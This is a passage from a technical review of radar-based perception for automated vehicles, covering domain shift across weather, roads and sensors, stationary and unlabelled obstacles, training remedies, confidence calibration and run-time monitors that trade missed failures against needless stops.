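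This is plausible, but the team did not test it by running both methods on the same recordings. The rain may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues give no rain rate for either dataset, and Smith and colleagues complain that a label such as "heavy" could mean 50 mm/h in one place, while another place regularly gets more than 100 mm/h. Until someone separates these factors, weather results from one radar and its processing are weak evidence about how another radar and its processing will perform.

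The team also used the Bosch data to test the effect of road type. They trained RTNH on city streets, rural roads or highways, with 200,000 labelled objects in each case, and tested each model on all three. In the city, the highway model had a 3D AP for cars of 30.3, compared with 38.6 for the model trained there. On rural roads it was about 5 points behind. The city model lost little on highways, scoring 45.8 compared with the highway model's 48.4. City frames in this dataset contain twice as many cars as highway frames, along with more buildings and roadside objects, so training on them prepares a model for highways better than highway training prepares it for the city.

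Zhang and colleagues consider road type less important than weather because it does not change how the radar signal travels. Snow does matter more than road type in K-Radar, but on Bosch's own data, moving from highway to city reduced a model's performance more than moving from clear weather to rain. A developer using these sensors would have had more reason to worry about city driving than rain, although rain gets more attention. Other changes in location, and changes in sensors or objects, can also cause domain shift.

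### Withholding fog and light snow

Hamilton and Heckman built a network that converts the radar tensor into inputs for a vision-language model, a system that normally describes images in words. It outputs a short caption that lists the nearest objects with their class, distance and rough direction. They trained it on 12 K-Radar recordings and tested it on four others. Fog and light snow appeared only in the test recordings, but the training set included one recording of heavy snow.

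Both radar models compared by weather kept an F1 above 0.44 in every condition. A camera model's F1 fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and over 90 per cent of the objects it predicted in those two conditions belonged to classes absent from the scene. The comparison favours radar somewhat, because the camera model was trained without a stage that the radar models had.

The radar captions are still far from reliable. The version with the fewest invented objects had a recall of 42 per cent across the test recordings, and 30 per cent of the objects in its captions were of a class not present in the frame. Its distances were off by 14 metres on average. The F1 score is also much less strict than AP, because a caption that mentions one car counts as correct if there is one car anywhere in the frame.

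This helps to reconcile the result with the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found in light snow. The Colorado models only had to identify what was present, and had already trained on rain, sleet and heavy snow. They also worked from the radar tensor, so K-Radar's selection of the strongest points did not affect them. Each kind of bad weather has only one test recording, from a single route, and Hamilton and Heckman write that the results do not show "that the pipeline has learned a weather-invariant representation".

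They also describe a failure that they would have missed in an ordinary training log. In an early version, the training error fell as expected, but the captions stayed the same when the team replaced the radar data with zeros or random noise. The model was producing likely captions for a road scene without using the radar data. A model with this fault could keep describing a normal road while wet snow blocked the radar. Rescaling the radar inputs solved the problem.

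### From a working signal to a safe vehicle

Radar signals get through fog, dry snow and ordinary rain if the sensor cover is reasonably clean and dry, but a trained model does not always still work in these conditions. Bosch's models coped with rain they had not been trained on, while K-Radar's failed in snow. Neither result can be used to predict how another sensor and network will perform. These tests also do not establish that a vehicle is safe, because safety depends on speed and braking as well as perception.

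Rain can reduce a radar's detection range below the car's stopping distance. Suppose the radar can just detect a pedestrian at 70 metres in clear air. By a rough calculation, rain of 25 mm/h and a wet cover that weakens the signal by 6 dB each way reduce this range to about 34 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on the wet road, it needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h and just avoids the pedestrian. From 60 km/h it needs 43 metres and hits the pedestrian.

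An operator could exclude heavy rain from the vehicle's operational design domain, but it is hard to tell when the car has reached such a limit. Smith and colleagues used five instruments on one small site, and their measurement of the rain rate could still be uncertain by up to 20 mm/h. A car on the road would depend on much coarser weather data. The rain rate also doesn't show whether there is water or mud on the sensor. Smith and colleagues conclude that a limit based on measured weather would have to be very conservative, and that the alternative is for the vehicle to monitor how well its own sensors are working.

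## New roads, sensors and objects

A radar network can also fail in clear weather with a clean sensor if the road, radar or object differs from those in its training data. Bosch's highway model lost accuracy in the city, and a stricter test on K-Radar produced a much larger drop.

*Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026), a paper from Bosch and two German universities, tests one point-cloud network on two splits of K-Radar. On the official split, where training and test frames come from the same recordings, the network's average precision (AP) over cars, large vehicles and pedestrians was 49.0. When the team kept 14 whole recordings for testing, AP fell to 24.7. AP for cars fell from 56.5 to 46.9, and AP for pedestrians fell from 39.1 to 0.5.

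Both tests used the same radar, and the second training set had more frames than the first, so neither a change of radar nor a shortage of frames can explain the fall. Some of the new test scenes may be harder, and the pedestrian score depends on only 1,408 labels. Even so, the network had probably learned to recognise particular pedestrians in particular streets, since it found almost none elsewhere.

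### Moving to another data set

A different data set usually changes the city, the car and the radar together. In *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three networks that combine radar and camera data on one data set and tested them on another, using View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet, which is from China. Because TJ4DRadSet is harder, the table compares each result with that of the same network when it was trained on the data set it was tested on.

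| Network | Trained on | Tested on | AP | AP with training on the test data set | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | View-of-Delft | TJ4DRadSet | 22.0 | 35.5 | 14 |
| RaCFormer | View-of-Delft | TJ4DRadSet | 25.1 | 40.3 | 15 |
| RCBEVDet | View-of-Delft | TJ4DRadSet | 22.7 | 37.4 | 15 |
| BEVFusion | TJ4DRadSet | View-of-Delft | 32.1 | 49.3 | 17 |
| RaCFormer | TJ4DRadSet | View-of-Delft | 32.7 | 54.4 | 22 |
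| RCBEVDet | TJ4DRadSet | View-of-Delft | 31.6 | 50.0 | 18 |

Every network lost between 35 and 40 per cent of its score. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the radar from that of the camera or the roads.

In *RadarOSV*, Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained on their own recordings on RaDelft, a dataset from another country that uses the same model of imaging radar with similar settings. The network often missed pedestrians and misclassified cyclists, and it sometimes reported parked vehicles and roadside structures as moving. It had made the same mistakes on familiar roads, but less often. RaDelft has no labels for class or speed, so the team inspected examples by eye and could not calculate an error rate.

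### What a network learns about its sensor

A network can adapt to its sensor's hardware as well as its signal processing. An antenna sends more power in some directions than in others, and the spacing of the antennas determines where sidelobes appear. A network trained to ignore one radar's sidelobes may report another radar's sidelobes as objects.

Mounting height changes the strength of the echoes. Part of the signal reflects off the road on its way to an object, and at some distances it cancels the part that travels directly. In the standard model of a flat, smooth road, this happens at

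$$d_n = \frac{2 h_r h_o}{n\lambda}$$

where $h_r$ and $h_o$ are the heights of the radar and the reflecting point, $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $n$ is a whole number. With both heights at 0.5 metres, the farthest of these fades is at 128 metres. Raising the radar by 10 centimetres moves it to 154 metres.

If a new bumper paint or plastic absorbs an extra 2 dB each way, the detection range shrinks by a fifth and the network receives weaker signals from every class of object.

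The radar's firmware determines which echoes become points. *STAR* cites several studies in which changing the filtering or point density alone substantially affected detection.

A supplier might therefore lower a threshold to find more pedestrians, and the extra points could make the network worse. The error rates the carmaker measured earlier apply to the old combination of radar, firmware and network. Engineers have to repeat at least part of the validation after such a change, and they can do so only if the supplier tells them about the change.

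Published measurements of this effect come mostly from other fields. *A Universal Raw-IQ Radar Encoder for Cross-Sensor Human Sensing* (2026) reports that radar classifiers for human activities degrade severely on a different sensor. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) describes the same problem for lidar. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) measured it in simulation for cameras moved between small cars and SUVs. None of these experiments measures how much AP a driving network loses when only the radar changes.

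### Stationary obstacles

Radar separates a moving car from its surroundings by speed, but this does not work for a stopped car. When a vehicle travels at 30 metres per second, a broken-down truck, a manhole cover and a distant sign gantry all approach it at 30 metres per second. Subtracting the vehicle's own motion raised average precision (AP) by 8.7 per cent in Meyer's experiments, but it gives all three objects the same speed, zero.

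The network then has to rely on height, signal strength and shape. At 100 metres, one degree of elevation corresponds to 1.7 metres. The underside of a bridge 4.5 metres above the road is 1.7 degrees above the roof of a car 1.5 metres high, and a good 4D radar can separate them. The top of a wooden beam 20 centimetres high is only 0.1 degrees above a manhole cover. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019) gives 80 to 150 metres as the distance for deciding whether the car can drive over an obstacle.

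*Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (2023) treats whether a car can drive over or under an object as a classification problem. Besides cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers, its labels include "overridable" objects, such as a drink can or a manhole cover, and "underridable" ones, such as a bridge or a street light. Mistaking a harmless object for an obstacle, or the reverse, can be dangerous. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* cites recordings in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events, though ten events are too few to estimate a rate.

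Slow objects cause similar problems. The network of Fang and colleagues classified some pedestrians and queuing cars moving at less than 2 metres per second as static. This happened more often when the car carrying the radar was also moving. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that a roadside radar detected only 56.8 per cent of vehicles, and gives slow, congested traffic as one reason.

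### Objects outside the label list

Lost cargo or a deer may be stationary and also belong to no class in the training data. Annotators draw boxes only around objects in the listed classes, so everything else counts as background. If a detector reports a fallen crate during training, it is penalized for a false target, and the network learns to suppress such detections. An overturned truck may also be stationary, and although it belongs to a listed class, the radar receives reflections from its roof or underside, which the training data may not include.

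*Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) trains a lidar network with some objects labelled "other" and tests whether it assigns unfamiliar objects to an unknown class. The paper acknowledges that it would be difficult to strictly define every object that could appear. The test objects are labelled, so people had already recognised each one.

Another approach is to estimate which space is occupied, regardless of what occupies it. Fang and colleagues argue that a car must determine whether an irregular obstacle blocks its path, even if the obstacle's category is unknown. Their network divides the scene into cells 20 centimetres wide and marks each as free, ground or object. Lidar supplies the labels, so annotators don't have to classify the objects. *NVRadarNet* (2022) describes a network that combines the two approaches by drawing boxes around objects of known classes, marking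 unclassified obstacles on an occupancy map and estimating the drivable free space.

Occupancy estimates are still coarse, especially far away. On K-Radar, the best model in *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* averaged 47.5 per cent overlap with the true cells within 12.8 metres and 27.8 per cent within 51.2 metres. An object that returns little power can also look like free space, and marking a cell as occupied does not show whether the car can drive over the obstacle.

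Lidar labels also penalise a network here for finding what only radar detects. Fang and colleagues label space behind a visible surface as free if it lies above the road layer, so the space occupied by a pedestrian whom a parked car hides from lidar is labelled free.

### More roads and varied echoes

The most direct remedy is to record data in more places. For *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025) collected 29 hours of raw radar data indoors, on foot outdoors and from a bicycle. They tested their network in places absent from the training data, and its prediction error was 2.8 to 5.8 per cent higher when it was trained on one setting than when it was trained on all three.

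Ten times as much data reduced the error by about 20 per cent. Huang and colleagues estimate that the gains would continue up to roughly 3,000 hours, or a hundred times their data set. If the trend held, that much data would reduce the error by about 36 per cent. But the error is averaged over all cells, so rare objects barely affect it. If a car encounters an overturned truck once in 10,000 hours on average, 3,000 hours of data would have only a 26 per cent chance of containing one.

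Augmentation creates varied copies of existing recordings, and for radar these copies must be physically realistic. Mirroring a scene from left to right produces a plausible new one. Moving a car from 20 to 40 metres also requires weakening its echo by 12 dB, or the network trains on something the radar could never measure. In the same experiments, the error in new places was 5.9 per cent higher without augmentation than with the full set, and 3.9 per cent higher with only mirroring and changes in strength and phase.

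All the recordings were made in daylight and fair weather with one type of radar, so they cannot be used to test whether varying the echoes prepares a network for a different antenna. Designers can also only use augmentation to imitate changes they have thought of.

### Adapting to a known destination

Domain adaptation uses data from the place or sensor where the network will operate. When Qiu and colleagues added 10 per cent of TJ4DRadSet's labelled training data to View-of-Delft, BEVFusion's AP on TJ4DRadSet rose from 22.0 to 25.5. With 30 per cent it reached 29.9, still below the 35.5 of a network trained fully on TJ4DRadSet. A carmaker can adapt a network this way before entering a new city or changing sensor supplier, but it cannot collect examples of an object it does not expect.

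The paper's own method needs no data from the destination. It varies the lighting, contrast and texture of the training images and trains the model to keep its combined radar-camera features stable under these changes. This raised BEVFusion's AP to 27.4, a larger gain than the 10 per cent of labelled data gave.

Two details weaken the result as evidence about radar. The method left the radar points unchanged, so it did not train the network for a different radar. The team also chose settings such as the strength of the image changes after comparing scores on the destination data sets, so those data sets were not fully withheld.

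### Built-in symmetries

Augmentation makes a network more likely to give the same answer when a scene shifts or rotates, but *RadarGNN* (2023) points out that it does not guarantee this. Another approach is to give the network only inputs that shifts and rotations leave unchanged, such as the distances between points rather than their absolute positions. The angle-equivariant networks for interference use a related idea.

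*Deep Radar Inverse Sensor Models for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2023) tests a network that produces its map in the radar's own coordinates, so the radar's position on the car matters less. The network trained on one arrangement of six radars and then ran on a second with slightly different positions. For two of the three radars compared, it identified occupied space better in the second arrangement than in the first.

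This is good evidence for small changes in mounting, but both arrangements used the same type of radar. Some differences also don't follow a simple symmetry. A more distant car returns fewer and weaker points, and no rotation or shift turns a truck's side into its underside.

### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining lets a network learn the structure of radar signals before it receives any labels. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* hides 40 per cent of the radar tensor's cells, smears the power in the rest and trains the network to predict the hidden values. An echo spreads over neighbouring cells, so it is partly predictable, unlike random noise. Ghost targets and steady clutter are predictable too, so the network still has to learn to separate them from real objects during later training with labels.

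On the 14 withheld recordings, pretraining a network that received the full tensor raised its AP from 30.6 to 36.4 and its pedestrian AP from 18.7 to 21.9. The point-cloud network's pedestrian AP was 0.5, so most of the improvement over it came from the tensor input, which had a separate axis for speed, rather than from pretraining. A simpler version of the pretraining lowered pedestrian AP to 15.2. The full tensor made the network 11 times slower than one using points.

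The paper reports that a pretrained network fine-tuned on a quarter of the labels outperformed a network trained on all of them without pretraining. That comparison used the official split, so a quarter of the labels may cover nearly all the same scenes as the full set.

Evidence on how radar networks perform with a new sensor comes from human sensing. *A Universal Raw-IQ Radar Encoder for Cross-Sensor Human Sensing* keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains a small final stage for each benchmark. This approach beat other methods by up to 22.9 points when both the person and the sensor were new. The result supports the idea that general radar features can transfer, though recognising one person's activity is much easier than finding a pedestrian in traffic.

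### Synthetic data and the missing scenes

In *L2RDaS*, Jung, Paek and Kong (2025) trained a generator to convert lidar scans into radar tensors, then applied it to data sets that lacked them. Adding the generated tensors to K-Radar's training data improved AP by an average of 4.25 per cent for three detectors. The generator had learned to imitate K-Radar's sensor, and the team tested the detectors on K-Radar, so the gain does not show that the detectors would work with another radar. The generated tensors also contain no speed information.

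The generator uses labelled bounding boxes to sharpen the echoes of known objects. It would not sharpen the echo of an unlabelled object, such as a fallen crate. *Generative Adversarial Synthesis of Radar Point Cloud Scenes* (2024) suggests generating rare events, such as a deer crossing the road, but someone must first think of each event, and the generator needs a realistic basis for the echoes.

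Simulation can add variety to the training data. In *RLM*, Mishra, Bansal and Bharadia (2025) pretrained a network on 110 hours of simulated driving, which improved detection even with few real labels, though the network still needed labelled recordings from the real radar. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) also reports better results from combining real and simulated data than from real data alone.

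Generated data can miss details that networks depend on. In *RadarGen* (2025), a detector trained on real radar did worse on generated point clouds, even though many of the generated points fell inside the correct boxes. The paper suggests the detector may have adapted to specific properties of the real data. A network trained on generated data could also adapt to properties that no real radar has.

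Real recordings of dangerous scenes would be a better test, but they are scarce. Jung and colleagues count only five public data sets with 4D radar tensors, compared with more than 30 for lidar, and report that manufacturers are reluctant to release tensors. Huang and colleagues write that even their 29 hours of data are too few to capture edge cases, and in 2024 Brühl and colleagues found no radar data set of safety-critical scenes. The public data sets in these experiments mostly contain ordinary traffic, so they cannot be used to measure how often a radar network would miss an overturned truck.

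## Recognising unfamiliar inputs while driving

No training set will contain every road, sensor fault and fallen load, so developers add a run-time monitor, which is software that estimates, while the car is driving, whether the perception system's output is reliable. If it is not, the car can rely more on other sensors, slow down or stop. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this online detection from offline searches of recorded data. Offline searches can be more thorough, but they happen too late to help a car that has already met the problem.

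### Confidence and calibration

The simplest warning sign is the confidence that a network attaches to each detection. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the network is right. Of 100 detections with a confidence of 90 per cent, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are, the network is overconfident by 30 points at that level. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of predictions with similar confidence:

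$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions and $N_b$ the number in group $b$.

*Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2021), from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, is an early study of how an automotive radar classifier performs in an unfamiliar scene. The team drove a car past seven kinds of stationary object, including a pedestrian, a bicycle and a stop sign, and trained a network to classify each from a small section of the radar map. They tested it on further drives through the same scene, then on a new scene with a different layout and some different cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Accuracy fell from 81.7 per cent in the familiar scene to 59.4 per cent in the new one. The average confidence of the wrong answers rose from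 82 to 85 per cent, so it could not be used to detect the new scene.

The team then corrupted the radar data at three strengths. Average accuracy was 76, 51 and 37 per cent, while confidence stayed high. They also tested the network on five objects absent from the training data, including sandbags and concrete blocks. A network that cannot tell seven classes apart should give each about 14 per cent confidence, but this one gave a single class very high confidence. It has to divide 100 per cent among the classes it trained on, so it has no output for an object that belongs to none of them.

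Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier, because a detection can have the right class but a misplaced box. *Beyond Classification* (2023) argues that object detection lacks a solid mathematical basis for defining calibration or estimating its error. Even a sound definition would not help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, because there is no detection whose confidence a monitor could check.

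### Correcting the confidence

Temperature scaling takes the raw class scores $z_i$ of a finished network and divides them all by one number $T$ before converting them to confidences:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a confidence of 94 per cent at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 74 per cent at $T = 2$. Changing $T$ never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose $T$ on held-out data, which usually resembles the training data.

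Patel and colleagues compared it with two more flexible methods. I-Max sorts the confidences into bins and corrects each bin, while the Gaussian-process method learns a smooth correction curve.

| Method | Calibration error, familiar scene | Calibration error, new scene | Confidence when wrong, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 85% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 74% |
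| I-Max | 0.011 | 0.155 | 66% |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.134 | 62% |

All three helped, but the correction worked far better in the familiar scene than in the new one. I-Max removed almost all of the error in the familiar scene but only half in the new one.

Label smoothing changes the training instead. An ordinary label assigns 100 per cent to the correct class, even for a stop sign at 35 metres that appears as one faint peak. In a second paper, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, moved a share $\epsilon$ of each label to the other classes, and increased that share with the object's distance $R$:

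$$\epsilon = 1 - e^{-\alpha (R - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})}$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.5$ and equally common classes, the label for the most distant object assigns about 66 per cent to the correct class. Another version uses echo power instead of distance. In a new scene, it cut the calibration error from 0.227 to 0.036 and the confidence of wrong answers from 67 to 45 per cent.

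Accuracy rose only from 52.5 to 53.5 per cent, so the network's confidence was now well calibrated but its answers were still wrong almost half the time. The averages also imply that correct answers had a mean confidence of roughly 54 to 67 per cent, not far above the 45 per cent for wrong ones. A monitor that rejected answers below a confidence cutoff would therefore discard many correct answers or let through many wrong ones. An overturned truck at close range is a further problem because it returns a strong echo, which the network is trained to associate with high confidence.

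### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. Their outputs should agree on familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones. A Bayesian neural network gets a similar effect from one model by giving each weight a range of plausible values and sampling from it. Rock and colleagues used distributions over weights to estimate the uncertainty of range–speed maps after removing interference.

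Kim, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Approximation-Based Trajectory Prediction and Tracking with 4D Radar*, used Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, on K-Radar. They ran the detector RTNH ten times per frame with random parts of the network switched off, grouped the overlapping boxes and measured how much the boxes in each group varied. Regions of high uncertainty were often false alarms. But if all ten runs miss a pedestrian, there are no boxes to compare, so the method registers no uncertainty there. Repeated runs also cause a delay that Patel and colleagues considered unacceptable in a car.

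Passing the uncertainty to the tracker did not always help. When Kim and colleagues gave uncertain detections less weight in their best tracker, false targets fell from 3,399 to 2,162, but missed objects rose from 7,154 to 8,528. The overall tracking score dropped slightly, from 0.542 to 0.537. These changes look more like the effect of a stricter cutoff than of better tracking.

A network can also learn to predict its own error in a single run. For a prediction $f$, a true value $y$ and a predicted spread $\sigma$, the training penalty is

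$$\frac{(y - f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A large $\sigma$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error, so the network learns how large its errors usually are for a given kind of input. Adding this penalty to RTNH cut false targets from 2,850 to 2,501, while misses rose from 8,403 to 8,538. *RaUF* (2026) trains a radar network with a similar penalty to estimate how uncertain each position is in different directions. However, $\sigma$ is itself a learned output, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar input for the same reasons as the prediction.

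*Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) compares an ensemble with evidential learning, a single-run method, for estimating the direction of one or two vehicles close together. Each network in the ensemble outputs a direction and a concentration $\kappa$. A $\kappa$ of 1,000 means a spread of about 1.8 degrees, 100 means about 5.7 degrees, and zero means every direction is equally likely. The ensemble was less uncertain on familiar data and reacted more strongly to severe disturbances. The evidential network's uncertainty changed more smoothly and was slightly more consistent in its ranking, so neither method was clearly better.

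Unlike these experiments, *Radar-based Road User Classification and Novelty Detection with Recurrent Neural Network Ensembles* (Scheiner, Appenrodt and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a car can flag a kind of road user absent from its training data. The Daimler study used real traffic and four 77 GHz radars. It trained 21 small networks on six classes, including one for measurement artefacts. Six of the networks each separate one class from all the others. If all six give their class a score below 0.55, the system labels the object unknown.

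The team withheld motorcyclists, scooters, wheelchair users, cable cars and dogs from training. The system flagged 29 per cent of their samples as unfamiliar, and the average F1 for the six known classes fell only from 91.5 to 90.8 per cent. The system mostly confused the withheld group with pedestrians, which matters little for a wheelchair user. Classifying an unfamiliar road user as an artefact would be much worse, because the car might then ignore it. The group contained only 22 road users, and the team used about half of its samples to choose the 0.55 threshold, so 29 per cent may be optimistic for objects of which a developer has no examples.

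### Reconstruction error and distance

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If it trains only on familiar data, it should rebuild unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", data badly, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. In *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) trained an autoencoder on people walking indoors and tested it on moving household objects such as fans, swinging laundry and robot vacuum cleaners.

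The system reached an AUROC of 90.7 per cent, using an alarm score calculated from the compressed code alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar sample gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

Their next system, described by Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *MCROOD*, has separate decoders for people sitting, standing and walking, and raises an alarm only if all three rebuild the input badly. The comparison below includes a method based on distance in feature space. That method takes the internal values $z$ that a classifier computes for an input and measures how far they lie from the average $\mu$ of each known class:

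$$d^2 = (z - \mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z - \mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the values normally vary, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar samples vary a lot. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and the first two rows use the same classifier.

| Alarm score | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low classifier confidence | 47.3 | 40.7 | 95.4 |
| Distance in feature space | 97.2 | 90.4 | 82.8 |
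| Reconstruction error (MCROOD) | 97.5 | 92.1 | 96.6 |

Classifier confidence was worse than guessing for people who sat or stood still. Even a method with good scores can have a high error rate. For standing people, MCROOD had a false-positive rate of 51 per cent at the threshold that gave a true-positive rate of 95 per cent.

An autoencoder can miss an unfamiliar input that is simple enough to rebuild easily. When MCROOD worked on single frames instead of 2.5 seconds of data, its AUROC for sitting people fell to 12.7 per cent, which means it usually rebuilt the unfamiliar household objects better than the person. The distance method fails when the classifier computes similar internal values for two different things, as it might for a wheelchair user and a pedestrian.

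Much of the published radar work on out-of-distribution detection concerns short-range indoor sensors like this one. *FARE* (2025) covers face recognition at 60 GHz, and Janjua, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *CAN*, cover hand gestures. Kahya and colleagues tested in rooms absent from the training data, which is a fair test of a new place, but several features of their set-up do not carry over to a road:

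- Their radar stays still, and the processing removes everything stationary. On a road, this step would delete a fallen crate before the monitor could examine it.
- Their people are 1 to 5 metres away. By the fourth-power law, an echo from 60 metres is 160,000 times weaker than one from 3 metres, so a distant pedestrian may look unfamiliar merely because the echo is faint.
- At 50 km/h, a car travels 35 metres during the 2.5 seconds of data that MCROOD needs.

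### Checks against physics and other sensors

Some checks don't rely on a learned idea of what is familiar. If an object's distance falls from 60 to 59 metres in a tenth of a second, the radar should also measure a closing speed of about 10 metres per second. *RaUF* uses the speed data in a related way to suppress false reflections. But the gain can be small. When Kim and colleagues added a speed comparison to their tracker, false targets fell only from 2,867 to 2,850. Mirror-image ghosts pass this check because their distance and speed are consistent with each other.

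Comparing the radar with a second sensor is a stronger check. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes treating disagreement between camera and radar as a warning sign, and notes that either sensor may be wrong. The radar may correctly detect a car that the camera misses in fog. The camera may correctly show an empty lane beside a metal wall where the radar reports a ghost object. Disagreement therefore justifies caution but does not show which sensor is right. The check gives no warning if both sensors miss the same object.

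### What the car does with an alarm

An alarm about the sensor itself is often the easiest to act on. *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction* (2026) describes sensor blockage as a common problem that is not yet widely studied. A radar monitor can check for the change a water film makes to the returned signal, as Hassen proposed, or for an unexplained drop in the number and strength of echoes. Mud on the sensor and an empty road can both cause such a drop, so the second method needs a comparison with another radar or a map of fixed objects.

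The mildest response is to give the doubtful sensor less weight. A standard rule weights each sensor by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is its stated uncertainty. Suppose the stated uncertainty in a car's sideways position is 0.5 metres for the radar and 1 metre for the camera. The radar then gets 80 per cent of the weight. If a reflection shifts the radar's estimate by 3 metres while its stated uncertainty stays the same, the combined position is wrong by 2.4 metres, which can place the car in the wrong lane on the system's map. If the radar's stated uncertainty rose to 3 metres, the error would be only 0.3 metres.

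*CRUISE* (2026) applies this idea within a neural network, giving less weight to uncertain regions of the camera, lidar or radar data. Park and colleagues train their network directly to identify which parts of the camera image the weather has degraded, instead of leaving it to learn this from detection errors. Their reliability map covers only the camera, so it would not reduce the weight of a radar covered in mud. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, designed a network that keeps working when any of the three sensors degrades or fails, because many earlier designs assume that all three are always available.

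Fixed rules can also supervise a learned module. *Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems*, an SAE paper (Jain, 2026), compared a conventional radar pipeline with a learned one in the driving simulator CARLA. The architecture limits the learned module with deterministic supervision, which always applies the same rules to the same input, and confidence gating, which blocks detections below a set confidence. In bad conditions the learned module had better recall and F1, with a moderate increase in false positives. A lower confidence cutoff can have the same effect, so the result is weak evidence for the supervision. The gate also depends on how well confidence is calibrated. The wrong answers in Bosch's new scene had an average confidence of 85 per cent, and many of them would have passed the gate.

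If the sensors have lost range, the car can slow down. With a detection range $R$, a reaction time $t$ and a deceleration $a$, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2R}{a}} - t\right)$$

With the reaction time and braking from the earlier wet-road example, a car with a detection range of 70 metres can stop in time from 78 km/h, and one with a range of 35 metres can stop from 53 km/h. Slowing down helps less if the network treats an object as background at every distance, because the car still hits it, though at a lower speed.

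At level 3 the car can hand control to a person. If that person needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 108 km/h travels 300 metres first, further than the radar in the earlier examples can detect a truck. Handover can therefore deal with worsening rain but not with an obstacle already in view. A driverless car has to make a minimal-risk stop, which means stopping where it creates the least danger. The hard shoulder is usually better than the lane, but reaching it requires the same perception system that triggered the stop. If the car stops in its lane, it becomes a stationary obstacle, which is hard for other cars' radars to distinguish from harmless objects.

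### Missed failures and needless stops

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that needless interventions make the perception system less available. They can also cause crashes. In an invented example, a fleet drives for 1,000 hours and its monitor makes one check per second, or 3.6 million in total. The perception system fails dangerously 100 times. One in 20 failures that trigger no alarm leads to a crash. Every alarm makes the vehicle stop, and one in 1,000 stops causes a rear-end crash.

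| Monitor's threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless stops | Crashes from misses | Crashes from stops | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 360 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 3,600 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 36,000 | 0.05 | 36.1 | 36.1 |

At the middle threshold, only 0.1 per cent of checks raise a false alarm, but dangerous failures are so rare that 98 per cent of the stops are needless. The high threshold catches the fewest failures, yet it results in the fewest crashes. If crashes from behind are much less severe, each counting for a tenth of a crash caused by a miss, the middle threshold is best, with a weighted total of 0.9 compared with 2.0 for the high one. A milder response to weak alarms, such as slowing slightly, has a similar effect because it makes each false alarm less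 harmful.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) recommends separately scoring how much danger a monitor removes, how much remains, and how much the monitor reduces availability. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can still score poorly. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Its monitor therefore predicts whether the car's planned path will lead to a collision. Because this monitor uses the planning network's outputs, its error rates do not apply to a radar monitor, but they show how hard it can be to balance safety and availability.

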